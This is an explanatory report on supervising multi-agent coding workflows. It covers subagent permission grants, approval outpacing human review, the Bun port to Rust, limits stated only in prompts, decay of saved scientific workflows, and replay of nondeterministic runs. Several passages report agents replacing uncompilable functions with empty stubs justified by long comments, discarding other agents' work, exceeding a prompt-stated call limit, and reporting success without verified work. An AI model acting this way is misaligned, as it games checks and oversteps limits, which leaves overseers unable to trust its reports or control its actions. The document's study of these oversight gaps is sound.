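People can limit damage more directly by restricting each subagent's tools and files. In ClawArena-Team, Xiong and colleagues tested how well 12 models set these restrictions as the lead agent, using 41 scenarios with 258 rounds of questions. The lead agent could read only text and open only part of the workspace, so it had to delegate. All the subagents came from the same small pool of Gemma 4 models, so differences in the scores were mainly due to the lead agents.

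When the lead agent created a subagent, it had to list the tools and file paths that the subagent could use. The benchmark compared these grants with what the subagent went on to do:

- **Tool precision** is the share of granted tool types that the subagent used.
- **File precision** is the number of files the subagent opened, divided by the number it was allowed to open.
- **Read-only compliance** is the share of read-only subagents that received no tool for changing files.

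If a checker in the permission audit could open all forty files but opened only two, its file precision would be 5%.

| Lead agent | Tasks completed | Tool precision | File precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 74.4% | 76.4% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.6% | 79.9% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 58.9% | 73.9% | 46.3% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 34.5% | 22.4% | 11.7% |

The best result for file precision was Fable 5's 49.2%. Read-only compliance was much higher, at 92% or more for every model except GLM-4.7 Flash. Models seem better at following a clear rule, such as not giving an editing tool to an agent that only reads, than at predicting which files an agent will need. The test did not include the newest models of late 2026, which may do better.

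Low file precision doesn't always mean that access was granted carelessly. A checker looking for a shared permission test may need access to a folder without opening every file in it. A checker limited to its own file would score 100% but raise the false alarms about shared code.

The software blocked subagents' attempts to open files they hadn't been granted. GPT-5.5's subagents averaged about 0.5 such attempts each, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's averaged 5.8. Lead agents also granted files that their subagents didn't open.

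Because each grant is an explicit list, software can compare it with the trace and measure the excess. But the list doesn't stop the lead agent from granting too much. The permission audit's program has no such lists. Its subagents all work under the user's general rules, so a reader can't tell from the program which files each one may open.

ClawArena-Team also doesn't show whether programs lead to better grants than conversation does, because Xiong and colleagues give one file-precision score per model for both methods combined. Lead agents could use either method, and workflow programs made up 3% to 23% of their delegation calls, depending on the model.

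### Approval without understanding

All these controls depend on people paying attention. In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue that approval loses its meaning when agents produce work faster than people can check it. As long as decisions don't need approval faster than a person can properly verify them, the person who approves them can also understand them. When decisions come much faster than that, the person still has the authority to approve them but no longer has time to understand them. Romanchuk and Bondar call this a responsibility vacuum if nobody else has both the authority and the understanding.

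They argue that people in this position mistake a completed procedure for a verified result. In their example, software treats a job as complete if its output contains the word "COMPLETE", no tasks remain open, and the agent has confirmed completion at least twice. None of these conditions tests the work itself. Another function accepts the text "tests: pass" as evidence that tests passed, although an agent could write those words without running any.

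The permission audit has the same weakness. A challenger that never opened its file can still return `refuted: false`. The answer fits the schema, the program finishes normally, and the finding goes into the report as though the challenger had tested it.

Romanchuk and Bondar also claim that adding automated checks makes the problem worse, because reviewers look at the results instead of the code. They offer no measurements, and the claim seems too strong. A good check can catch a fault a tired reviewer would have missed, even if it also encourages that reviewer to read less. Their argument also shows only that people can't verify work above some rate, not that a given team has reached that rate.

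Their point about records is more convincing. An approval looks the same in the log whether the reviewer studied the work or only glanced at a green tick. So if users approved 95% of orchestration programs, the programs might be good, or the users might not be reading them. A better test would be to plant faults in some programs and count how many users noticed them before approving.

Organisations have three options, according to Romanchuk and Bondar. They can slow the agents to the pace of human review, make someone responsible for a whole batch of work instead of each decision, or let the system decide and accept liability for the results. An orchestration program makes the batch approach more practical, because one person can review the process behind thousands of changes instead of reading each one.

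### The port of Bun

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes something close to a trial of this approach, the translation of the JavaScript tool Bun from the Zig programming language to Rust. Jarred Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought it in December 2025, so this is an insider's account.

At its peak, the run produced about 1,300 lines of code a minute. The finished change added just over a million lines in total, including the roughly 750,000 lines of Rust. Reading all of it at one line per second would take about 280 hours without a break, which is longer than the eleven days the port took. Sumner concentrated on the process instead:

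- **Before the run**, Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, read through the resulting guide, and tried the process on 3 of the 1,448 files.
- **During the run**, Sumner monitored the workflows, read their outputs, and had Claude change the programs when something went wrong.
- **Before accepting the code**, Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, tried some commands by hand, and checked that the reviewing agents were catching discrepancies. Sumner also read "a lot of the code" next to the original.

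Some of the most useful interventions came early. About two minutes into the full translation, agents sharing one copy of the code began running commands that hid or discarded each other's changes. Sumner had Claude add a ban on those commands to the workflow before the run resumed. Later, agents told to make the code compile replaced the functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

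Both fixes were instructions in prompts, so they worked only because the agents followed them. Some tests used so much memory or started so many processes that Sumner wanted "stronger isolation than 'please'" and had the operating system limit memory and processor use. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

Two days after Sumner accepted the new code, Jiacai Liu (2026) objected that nobody had read all of it. Liu pointed out that tests check known behaviour in known situations and can miss errors that appear under heavy load or when several operations happen at once.

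The results give both of them some support. The reviewing agents caught serious faults, including code that compiled but would have freed the same piece of memory twice. Every test passed on all six platforms, with more than a million individual checks on each of the three for which Sumner gives figures. But by July people had found 19 faults that the port introduced, all of which Bun's developers fixed. In one case, the Rust compiler removed a necessary step from the released version because the step was inside a check meant only for debugging. The Zig version had run that step in every build. Nineteen is a small number for a change this large, but it includes only the faults found by then.

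The port has held up reasonably well since. Claude Code has used it since 17 June, which Willison confirmed by inspecting an installed copy (*Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*, 2026). Jarred, Ciro and colleagues announced the first stable release on 20 August (*Bun 1.4*, 2026), about six weeks after the date Sumner had first given. Another update fixed 166 issues in October (Sumner, *Bun v1.4.3*, 2026), but that number doesn't show how many came from the port.

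Reviewing the work that followed may be harder. Lockwood (2026) found in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* that open proposals from Bun's coding bot rose from 1,277 to 2,475 between 9 and 27 July, or about 67 a day. In August, Piirainen counted more than 5,000 open proposals in all (*Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*). Over the previous month, the bot had made about 15,800 commits (recorded sets of changes) and Sumner had made 790. These figures fit Romanchuk and Bondar's concern that agents can outpace reviewers. But a growing queue means that the project wasn't accepting everything the bot proposed.

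The port was also unusually easy to check. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely attributes its success partly to an engineer who knew the code well and to an extremely strong test suite. The old version of Bun also showed how the new one should behave in almost every case. The permission audit has nothing comparable, because nobody has a list of the files that really lack a permission test. Its user would have to rely much more on reading the findings.

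### When the limit is only a prompt

Some limits look binding in a program but are only requests to a model. Dhruv, Knobbe and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difference in *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering*. They used agents to translate parts of a large particle-physics program from Fortran to C++. In one arrangement, an author agent translated files and a reviewer agent checked them, for up to five cycles. The researchers ran this loop eight times in CodeScribe, their own software, and three times as a Claude Code workflow that Claude had written under detailed supervision.

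CodeScribe counted each agent's model calls and checked its tool calls before running them. The Claude Code workflow put the same kinds of limits in the agents' prompts. Its author agents often exceeded them, and one made 67 model calls against a limit of 30. In CodeScribe, no agent exceeded the limit.

The workflow's program couldn't have counted those calls, because they happened inside a single subagent and the program received only its final answer. Someone reviewing the program might see the number 30 in a prompt and assume the software enforced it. A reviewer should therefore check whether each limit is enforced by code or only stated in a prompt.

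The comparison isn't entirely fair to Claude Code, because the two systems differ in other ways, the researchers built one of them, and three runs is a small sample. The overruns also seem to have increased spending more than they hurt results. Using Opus 5, the Claude Code loop translated 13 and 15 files in its two runs, at $1.88 and $1.18 per file. CodeScribe, using the same model, translated 12 to 15 files per run at about $1 each.

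Dhruv and colleagues also kept the agents from getting too far ahead of the human reviewers. The agents worked on groups of about five files. A script blocked any new group while three finished groups awaited a person's approval, or while any waiting group contained a failed file. This is Romanchuk and Bondar's option of slowing the agents to the pace of review. Only people were supposed to write to the approvals file. CodeScribe protected the file, but the Claude Code agents had unrestricted command-line access and were only instructed not to edit it. Dhruv and colleagues don't mention any agent approving its own work.

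The approvals were in addition to a demanding test. For each translated file, the software first altered the code on purpose and confirmed that a benchmark result changed, which showed that the benchmark used the file. It then restored the code and compared the result with the Fortran original. A similar test for the permission audit would remove a permission test from one file and see whether the checker detected that it was missing.

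Even this test left some decisions for people. One Fortran file defined four levels of numerical precision, and the instructions didn't specify how to represent them in C++. Some runs used real number types and others used plain integers. Both versions passed every benchmark because the rest of the translated code never used the definitions. The first Claude Code run flagged the file for human review instead of choosing.

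That run also saved a note about the file in Claude Code's memory, a folder in the user's private settings. In three later runs, agents followed the note and skipped the file, but the researchers' records didn't show the note's influence. Skipping the file was reasonable, but a mistaken note could have influenced later runs in the same way. The note wasn't in the workflow's program, so a person who read the program before approving those runs would not have found it.

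## What did scientific workflows show about rerunning saved programs?

Claude Code can save a program that a model wrote, so a team could rerun the permission audit in a year by typing the program's name. The audit might differ even though the program's eleven lines were the same. The model behind the checkers could have changed, as could their tools, the forty files, and any notes or settings outside the program that affect the agents.

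Agent systems are too new for anyone to know how well their saved programs will run after several years. Scientists have shared similar programs since the 2000s, and researchers have tested large numbers of them to see which still run.

### Why scientists expected programs to last

A scientific workflow is a program that passes data through a series of tools. *Reusability Challenges of Scientific Workflows* (Alam, Roy and Serebrenik, 2023) describes one that takes a newly assembled genome and a reference genome. The tools are Busco, which looks for genes the new assembly should contain, and Quast, which compares the assembly with the reference. The workflow then returns a table and a report. A workflow management system starts each tool once its inputs are ready and passes the results on, much as Claude Code does with subagents.

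*FAIR Computational Workflows* (2019) explains why scientific workflows seemed likely to make science easier to repeat. People can package an automated method and move it to another computer, where users with different levels of expertise can run it. The workflow also documents the method, and the software that runs it can record the inputs, settings and history of each run. The case for orchestration programs is much the same.

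Taverna and Galaxy, two of the best-known workflow systems, took opposite approaches to tools. Taverna let a workflow call almost any service on the web, whoever ran it. Galaxy offers more than 8,400 tools through a web page, and its operators control which versions are available. The Common Workflow Language is a shared format that lets different systems read the same workflow. *Towards FAIR protocols and workflows* (Celebi, Rebelo Moreira and colleagues, 2019) calls it the de facto standard for this purpose.

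A saved workflow is only part of what determines a result. Missier, Woodman and colleagues (2014) describe a run with a short formula:

*trace* = exec(*W*, *d*, *ED*, *wfms*)

Here *W* is the workflow, *d* is the input data, *ED* is the external dependencies, such as web services and databases, and *wfms* is the workflow management system. Saving the program preserves only *W*. The other three can change between runs, and researchers call the resulting failures workflow decay. In the permission audit, *W* is the eleven lines of code, *d* is the forty files, the model is an external dependency, and Claude Code is the management system.

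### What happened when people tried again

*Why workflows break*, by Zhao, Gomez-perez and colleagues (2012), is the best-known study of workflow decay. It covered about 100 Taverna workflows that scientists had written between 2007 and 2012 and shared on myExperiment, a site that held roughly 2,200 workflows in early 2012, according to Soiland-Reyes (2012), in *myExperiment 2.0*. Missier and colleagues report that more than 80% of the workflows studied failed to run or failed to produce the expected results. They don't find this surprising, because experimental workflows often depend on experimental services that change frequently or lose their maintainers.

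Galaxy's workflows did better, though on an easier test. Alam and colleagues began with 1,503 workflows in three repositories. They removed duplicates, old versions and the 17.9% that had no proper name or description, then picked 307 at random and tried to reuse each one by hand. By their percentages, 130 worked unchanged, 95 worked after repairs, and 82 couldn't be reused. They didn't compare the outputs with the original results, so a workflow that gave a different answer could still count as reusable. Removing the badly described workflows first probably improved the figures too.

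The largest studies concern Jupyter notebooks, documents that combine text, blocks of code called cells, and the results of running those cells. Notebooks are less structured than Galaxy workflows, but their stored results make reruns easy to compare. In *A Large-scale Study about Quality and Reproducibility of Jupyter Notebooks*, Pimentel, Murta and colleagues ran notebooks from GitHub, a code-sharing site. In *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, Samuel and Mietchen (2023) looked only at notebooks linked to published papers and ran their study twice, in 2021 and 2023. Samuel and Mietchen (2022) reported the 2021 results in a paper with the same title.

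| | GitHub, repositories from 2013–2018 | Biomedical, 2021 | Biomedical, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notebooks tried | 863,878 | 4,169 | 15,817 |
| Ran without errors | 24.1% | 9.5% | 7.6% |
| Gave the same results | 4.0% | 5.9% | 5.6% |
| Gave the same results, among those that ran | 17% | 62% | 73% |

In all the studies, most notebooks didn't run, but the studies differ widely on how often a working notebook gave a different result when rerun. Part of this gap may come from which notebooks they sampled. About 22% of the unique GitHub notebooks contained words such as "homework" or "assignment", and students seldom write exercises for others to rerun. Pimentel and colleagues also ran the cells in the order the notebooks' authors had last used, not from top to bottom, and they say this may have lowered their rate of matching results.

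These failure rates come from automated reruns by people who hadn't written the notebooks, often with a fixed set of libraries and a time limit. A notebook's author could probably have fixed many of the failures in minutes, but an outside auditor didn't write the code either and may not be able to ask the author.

The Galaxy results also give a reason to prefer a program to a conversation. Alam and colleagues repaired 95 of the 177 workflows that didn't work unchanged, just over half, because they could see which tool or connection had failed and replace it. Someone repeating a conversation has only the original request and a transcript, and the lead agent may divide the work differently the second time.

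### Why the programs broke

*Best practices for workflow design*, by Hettne, Wolstencroft and colleagues, lists the main causes of failure in the Taverna study as unstable outside services, missing example data, missing execution environments and poor descriptions. The Galaxy and notebook studies add a fifth, changed tools. All five could affect a saved orchestration program.

A Taverna workflow stops working if it depends on a web service that has closed. Of the causes of failure that Hettne and colleagues list, this is the only one they say a workflow's designer may be unable to prevent. The nearest equivalent for the permission audit is a model that its provider retires. The program would then need another model, which might miss permission tests that the first one found or raise new false alarms.

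Silently updating a model could do more harm than retiring it, because calling a closed service usually causes an error, while an updated model still returns the file name, true-or-false value and quotation that the schema requires. The permission audit's program doesn't name a model, so a reader can't tell from the code which one produced last year's report.

In Galaxy, 39.1% of the workflows needed newer versions of their tools, and 12.4% used at least one tool that Galaxy had withdrawn. Another 3.9% failed to load, so Alam and colleagues couldn't see what they contained. Some repairs were simple. In one workflow, replacing the tool `flagstat` with its successor, `Samtools flagstat`, gave the same kind of output.

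Samuel and Mietchen, who study reproducibility, had this problem with their own software. When they repeated their study after two years, they had to change the code to deal with outdated functions, conflicts between libraries and other errors.

The permission audit depends on how Claude Code's functions behave. `pipeline()` currently replaces a failed checker's answer with `null`, which leaves the report incomplete. If a later version stopped the whole run instead, the same eleven lines would produce no report. That would arguably be an improvement, but the program's text wouldn't show the change.

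About 12.6% of the GitHub notebooks failed because they couldn't open a file. Some authors had left the data out of the repository, and others had written a path that existed only on their own computer.

The permission audit has a similar gap, because the lead agent supplies the forty paths when it starts the program. Someone who saves the program without the list can't tell which files it covered. The files will also have changed after a year. Those changes are the reason to rerun the program if the team wants to audit the current code, but checking last year's findings requires last year's files. Software projects normally keep every earlier version of their code, so recording the version's identifier is enough to recover those files. Scientists who rely on a changing public database often have a harder time recovering the data they used.

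**Undeclared environments.** A program's environment is everything that has to be on the computer for it to run, such as the operating system, the libraries and their settings. Only 13.7% of the GitHub notebooks came from repositories that declared the libraries they needed. Installing those libraries failed for 63% of these notebooks, and even when it succeeded, many of the lists were incomplete.

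Notebooks can also depend on steps their text doesn't show. Suppose one cell sets a counter to 0 and the next adds 1. If the author ran the second cell twice, the saved notebook shows a result of 2 beside code that should give 1. Jupyter numbers each execution, and 76.9% of the GitHub notebooks that Pimentel and colleagues ran had at least one gap in the numbering. A gap means the author ran something that is no longer visible, though it may not have affected the result.

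Dhruv and colleagues' translation workflow provides a close parallel, because a memory note led later runs to skip a file. Someone running the same program on another computer without the note might have got a different result. A user's permission settings, project instructions and installed tools can affect a run in the same way.

Alam and colleagues classed one Galaxy workflow as impossible to reuse because its author had described it poorly. The workflow kept only the rows with "yes" in column 14, but its author hadn't said what data it was for, and none of the standard formats the researchers checked had a column 14 with that value. A later step replaced some text in a column, but the author hadn't specified which text.

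Orchestration programs have an advantage here because their prompts are in ordinary language. "Does any function lack a permission test?" is much easier to understand than a filter on column 14. But a reader still can't tell from the prompt what counts as a permission test, or from the program why only flagged files go to a challenger. If those decisions came up in the conversation before the lead agent wrote the program, whoever saves the program should save the conversation too.

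### Fixing versions and packing the environment

The simplest remedy is to pin versions, or name the exact version of each library or tool instead of accepting the latest. Pimentel and colleagues recommend this, along with testing the list of versions on a clean computer. Missier and colleagues built their comparison method on e-Science Central, a system that stores old versions of workflows, data and services. The system uses the latest version of a service by default, but a user can choose an older one if it is still available.

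Pinning library versions alone seems to help only a little. Among the GitHub notebooks, installation failed for 61% of the files in the format that usually pins versions, compared with 68% for a more flexible format. In the 2023 biomedical study, all the declared libraries installed for 10,388 notebooks, but 88% of those notebooks then stopped with an error. Samuel and Mietchen suspect that many installation failures came from unlisted libraries that the declared ones needed.

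A container goes further by packing a program together with its libraries and system files, so that it can run in nearly the same environment elsewhere. A virtual machine also includes its own operating system. The GitHub study indirectly supports this approach. Notebooks with no declared libraries ran in a large standard bundle of scientific software, and 31% of them failed because a library was missing or wouldn't load. Notebooks with declared libraries got only what was listed, and 45% of them failed for the same reason. A complete environment therefore seems to work better than a precise but incomplete list, though the two groups of notebooks may have differed in other ways. Neither notebook study tested containers directly.

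How much a container helps depends on what the program relies on. Missing or unusable libraries stopped 6,588 of the biomedical notebooks in 2023, far more than any other error, and a good container would have prevented many of those failures. A container would have helped Taverna workflows much less. *Cloud Infrastructure Provenance Collection and Management to Reproduce Scientific Workflow Execution* (Hasham, Munir and McClatchey, 2018) cites an estimate that missing information about the environment caused 12% of the failures among Taverna workflows. If about 80% of the workflows failed, perfect records of the environment would have prevented failure in at most one workflow in ten.

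In this respect, an orchestration program is more like a Taverna workflow than a notebook. A container can hold Claude Code, its settings, the forty files and the checkers' tools, but not a model that runs on the provider's computers. The user can name a dated version of the model, if the provider offers one, until the provider retires it. A user who needs the same model for longer could keep a copy of one with downloadable weights, though it might be a weaker auditor.

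Pinning tools also keeps errors and security problems that later versions fix, and newer models may find missing permission tests that older ones overlooked. A team would reasonably pin every tool and model version to check last year's report and use the latest versions for this year's audit.

### Examples, tests and packages

Hettne and colleagues recommend ten practices for making workflows last longer, including providing sample inputs with their expected outputs, describing every step, choosing reliable services, and building checks into the workflow. They followed these practices in a set of Taverna workflows that searched the scientific literature for information about genetic variants. Taverna had no testing feature, so they tested the workflows on a small, well-understood sample and planned to repeat the test every month.

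Their paper is a position paper with one worked example, and they don't compare these workflows with others that didn't follow the advice. A monthly test can reveal within weeks that a service has closed, while somebody may still remember how the workflow should behave, but it can't prevent the closure.

This is probably the most useful practice to copy for orchestration programs, because a test with known answers can detect a change in the model that version numbers don't show. For the permission audit, the team could save a small application with ten files, three of which lack a permission test. One of the other seven could rely on a test in shared code, which is a known source of false alarms. If the audit used to find all three and now finds one, something has changed, even if the program still finishes normally.

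Another remedy is the research object, a package that bundles workflows with their data, related documents, descriptions and the provenance of their results. A research object for the permission audit would contain the program, the list of paths, the version of the code, the model's name, the settings, the trace and the final report.

Celebi and colleagues' study of PREDICT, a method for finding new uses for existing drugs, shows why a package like this is useful. Other researchers had cited PREDICT more than 400 times, but neither its original data nor its software was available. Celebi and colleagues built an open version, OpenPREDICT, and recorded its general method, exact instructions and runs in a form that software can search.

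They evaluated this record by using it to answer questions such as which version of the workflow each run used, what changed between versions, and which steps a person carried out by hand. The answers would help an auditor, but having all of them doesn't guarantee that the workflow will still run in five years.

The data scientists Celebi and colleagues interviewed all wanted to keep a workflow's settings separate from its steps, so that they could change a setting without editing the workflow. The permission audit treats its list of files as a setting, but the wording of its question is written into the program. If someone edits the question there, last year's version is lost unless the team has kept a copy.

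### FAIR workflows

Much of this advice now comes under the FAIR principles for making research data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Researchers published them in 2016 and have since extended them to workflows. *An Ecosystem of Services for FAIR Computational Workflows* (Wilkinson, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the services developed around this idea, using the EOSC-Life Collaboratory, a European life-science project, as its main example.

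For a saved orchestration program, the four principles would mean roughly the following:

- **Findable:** the program has a lasting identifier and a description that people can search.
- **Accessible:** an auditor can obtain the program and its records, with permission if they are confidential.
- **Interoperable:** other systems can read it.
- **Reusable:** it comes with its version history, sample inputs and terms of use.

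Interoperability is the furthest from being achieved. Scientific workflow systems also have features unique to each, but Suter and Coleman (2025) observe that many of them offer similar functions and can manage the same kinds of workflow, which makes a shared format practical. The permission audit calls Claude Code's own functions, so the team would have to rewrite it to run it on LangChain's or Pydantic's system, then check that the new version treats failed checkers the same way.

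A workflow that follows all four principles can still break when a service it depends on closes, but the principles make the workflow easier to find, understand and repair.

### When the same program gives different answers

Most scientific tools give the same output each time they run with the same inputs, version and settings, so a different result suggests that something has changed. Model calls often vary even when nothing has changed. Suppose that each of six faulty files independently has a 90% chance of appearing in the permission audit's report. All six would then appear in only about 53% of runs, so a rerun that reports five is no evidence of decay. The team would need several runs before and after a suspected change to tell a worse model from ordinary variation.

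They would also need to decide what counts as the same result. Missier and colleagues point out that scientists face this problem too, because two files can be identical byte for byte, share the same structure, or differ in form and still support the same conclusion. Their software, PDIFF, compares the records of two runs to find where they diverge, and scientists can define similarity themselves for each type of data. For the permission audit, it would be useless to compare the wording of two reports. The lists of flagged files would be more informative, and comparing each checker's answer would show where the lists began to differ.

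Orchestration programs may also fail less visibly than notebooks. When a notebook can't find a file, it normally stops with an error, and most failures in both notebook studies were of this kind. A subagent that can't find its file may search for one with a similar name and carry on. This could let an audit continue after a harmless change, such as a renamed folder, or it could make the checker examine the wrong file. In a similar large-scale test, probably far more than 24% of orchestration programs would run without errors, but that percentage alone wouldn't show how many still did what their authors intended.

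## Can a multi-agent run be replayed?

Suppose a developer disputes last month's permission audit, which flagged `orders.js`, and a new run doesn't flag the file. The checker may have been wrong in either run, or someone may have fixed the file in between. The new run can't settle this, because it makes new model calls on the files' current contents.

To see what happened last month, the developer and the auditor need a replay from the recorded results, not a rerun. People also use "replay" loosely for **resumption**, which continues an interrupted run and reuses its finished results to avoid the cost of producing them again.

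### Why the same prompt gets different answers

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position it scores every possible token, and the software usually picks one at random, favouring high scores. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. Hosted models often give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the highest-scoring token and the answer should be the same every time.

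The variation comes from rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A model provider's server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the order of additions depends on the size of the batch. The number of other people using the service can therefore change the last digits of a token's score. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, that can change which one the model outputs, and the rest of the answer depends on that token.

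Thinking Machines Lab ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" through Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". After the researchers made the chips add numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

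Adding numbers in a fixed order is slower. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with the improved fixed-order version and 26 seconds without it. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the developers of SGLang, a popular model-serving program, later reduced the overhead to about 34%. But *LLM-42* (2026) found that one request that needs determinism can cut the throughput of its whole batch by 56%, because every other request in the batch has to use the slower method too. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this slowdown by processing each prompt alone and then padding every batch to one fixed size, so the chips can use their fast methods and still add in the same order each time. Its throughput was 15% to 324% higher than that of the fixed-order method.

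A server's "deterministic" mode may not be fully deterministic. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested four set-ups of the deterministic modes in SGLang and vLLM, another serving program. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four gave identical scores in every test. With Gemma 3 4B, all four gave some different scores in every kind of test, including when the server reused its work on an earlier prompt. Their own server, Vosti, gave identical scores in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and they used automated provers to verify that its scheduling and reuse of earlier work can't change the scores. The guarantee covers one fixed model and configuration, and it doesn't make the answers correct.

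Someone who runs their own model can therefore get repeatable answers, though the model will run somewhat slower. A user of a hosted model depends on the provider to offer this. Even a repeatable model will answer differently if a tool returns something new, for instance because a file has changed.

### How small differences add up

If each of 100 independent model calls has a 0.99 probability of repeating, the whole run repeats with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. For the run to repeat nine times out of ten, each call would need a probability of about 0.999. In the permission audit, forty checkers that each make four tool calls need about 200 model calls, one per tool call and one per final answer. At 0.99 per call, all 200 would repeat about 13% of the time.

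Real calls aren't independent, because a checker that opens a different file will probably do everything after that differently. The calculation still holds if 0.99 is the probability that a call repeats when all the calls before it have repeated.

Some differences between runs don't matter, and the share of runs that count as repeats depends on what is compared. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) had agents decide whether to repair, escalate or quarantine faulty data records. Claude Sonnet 4 handled 50 cases three times each. It reached the same decision all three times in 84% of the cases, but called the same tools in the same order in only 26%. In one case, a trade with a negative price, all three runs ended in "quarantine", but only one of them also called the tool that escalates to a person. An auditor who compared only decisions would have missed this difference.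 The 84% may be too high, because the software recorded "quarantine" whenever it couldn't read the agent's decision.

Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026) argue in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* that agents should be allowed to vary within a limited stage of the work, with a result accepted only if it meets conditions that people set beforehand. They consider identical repetition the wrong goal. In the permission audit, ordinary code could require every quotation in a finding to appear in the file. That seems a better aim for future runs than making forty checkers use the same words. It doesn't settle a dispute about last month's report, though, and Mandl and colleagues also want software to record how each accepted result came about.

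### Feeding recorded answers back

Replay gets around the variation by not calling the model at all:

1. During the original run, software saves every request to a model or tool together with the response.
2. For the replay, it starts the same program with the same inputs.
3. Each time the program makes a request, the software finds the matching record and returns the saved response.

Replaying the permission audit loads the forty saved findings back into the variable `checks`. The code then picks out the same six suspects, receives the six saved verdicts, and returns the original report word for word.

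This works only if the code between the requests is deterministic, so that the same responses always lead to the same next request. If the program picked ten cleared files at random for a second check, a replay would pick a different ten and find no saved responses for most of them.

Ordinary software uses the same method, called durable execution, for processes that have to survive a crash. An online shop's program might take a payment, wait three days and then ship the goods. If the computer fails on the second day, the system reruns the code from the start but uses the saved payment result, so the customer doesn't pay twice.

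Temporal, which makes such a system, requires developers to keep the workflow code deterministic and to put everything unpredictable, including model calls, into separate units called activities. During a replay, the system compares each command from the code with the recorded history and raises an error if they don't match. Microsoft's *Orchestrator function code constraints* sets similar rules for the company's own system. The coordinating code may not read the clock, generate random numbers or new identifiers, or contact the network directly. Developers can use substitutes whose values stay the same in every replay.

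### Resuming a workflow in Claude Code

Claude Code applies some of the same rules to orchestration programs. According to Anthropic's documentation, functions that read the current time or generate a random number cause an error inside a workflow, so that a relaunched program makes the same calls to `agent()`. If a program needs the date, the user can pass it in.

When a user relaunches a stopped run, Claude Code goes through the subagents in the order they start:

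- A subagent that had finished returns its saved result.
- A subagent that was still working when the user stopped the run starts over.
- If a subagent had failed, it runs again, and so does every subagent that starts after it.
- If a prompt differs from the one in the previous run, that subagent and every later one run again.

Suppose a program starts subagents A, B, C and D in that order, and B fails. On relaunch, the program reuses A's recorded result but runs B, C and D again, even if C and D had finished. If nothing failed but the user edits the program to start the subagents in the order A, C, B, D, then C, B and D all run again because the second subagent is now C, where the record has B.

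This rule could cause a lot of repeated work in the permission audit. If the third checker fails, the report leaves out its file, and the user might relaunch the program to fill the gap. The first two checkers' findings would come from the record, but the other 38 checkers would run again, followed by the challengers and the writer, even though 37 of those checkers had already finished. Some of the 37 might answer differently, so relaunching to recover one file could change findings that the user had already read and accepted.

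The rule does make sense for subagents that edit files. C may have read something B wrote, and the program's text doesn't show whether it did. Rerunning only the subagents that depended on B would require a record of those dependencies. The next section examines this kind of provenance.

Matching by prompt can also return outdated findings. A checker's prompt contains the path `orders.js` but not the file's contents. If someone edits the file between the stop and the relaunch, the prompt stays the same, so under Anthropic's rules the run reuses its saved finding about the old version. The report could then describe some files as they were before the stop and others as they were after the relaunch.

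Temporal is more permissive because it matches an activity by its type and identifier and ignores the arguments. If the permission audit ran on Temporal and a developer reworded the checkers' question halfway through, the finished checkers would keep their answers to the old question. This is convenient for updating a process that runs for months, but an auditor would have to find out which version of the question each answer belongs to. Claude Code would instead rerun all the checkers with the new question.

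Claude Code's relaunch feature is meant for resuming runs, so it is limited as an audit tool. The saved results stay with the user's session, and a new session has no earlier run to relaunch, so someone who receives only the program can't replay the run. Relaunching also restores only each subagent's final answer. To see how a checker reached its finding, an auditor needs a record of that subagent's model and tool calls.

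### Replaying up to a failure

In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) study failures using SymTrace, a system they built that records at that finer level. They gave 200 web tasks to each of three frameworks: AG2, in which agents converse; CrewAI, in which agents with set roles follow a process; and Magentic-One, in which a lead agent plans and delegates. All the agents used DeepSeek V4 Flash at temperature zero. Of the 600 runs, 536 failed, and these make up the SymFail dataset.

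Three annotators independently read each failed run and marked the earliest step where someone could have acted on the error. A fourth then reviewed the evidence and made the final decision. All three chose the same step in 74% of cases, and at least two did in 96%. They agreed less about the full diagnosis, which combined the step with the error types. In 100 cases, the fourth annotator's final diagnosis matched none of the first three.

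SymTrace saves each model and tool request with its response, along with the order of events and the links between them. For a replay, it restarts the original framework and returns a saved response only if the new request has the same position and content as the recorded one. If they differ, the replay stops. In this study, SymTrace replayed each run up to the step the annotators had marked and then let the agents continue live.

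| | Complete rerun | Replay up to the marked step |
|---|---|---|
| Same failure, average over three attempts | 67.97% | 80.78% |
| Same failure in all three attempts | 41.42% | 52.43% |

Replay did better in all three frameworks. The 80.78% doesn't mean that SymTrace got a fifth of the replays wrong. All 6,159 steps that it reconstructed matched the originals exactly, so the differences arose after the replay ended. Luan and colleagues give several reasons:

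- **Short replays.** In 381 of the 536 cases, the failure came so early that SymTrace could reuse only two or three steps. Replay beat rerunning by 9.8 percentage points in those cases, by 17.8 points with four to eight reused steps, and by 25.7 points with nine or more.
- **Fresh model calls.** In one AG2 task, three attempts shared an identical beginning and then gave three different unsupported answers.
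- **Outside services.** In another task, Wikipedia had answered the original request normally but rejected the one in the replay, with a code that means too many requests.
- **Errors in judging.** A model decided whether each attempt showed the same failure. When people checked 72 of its verdicts, they found five clear mistakes, and in all five the model had missed a genuine reproduction.
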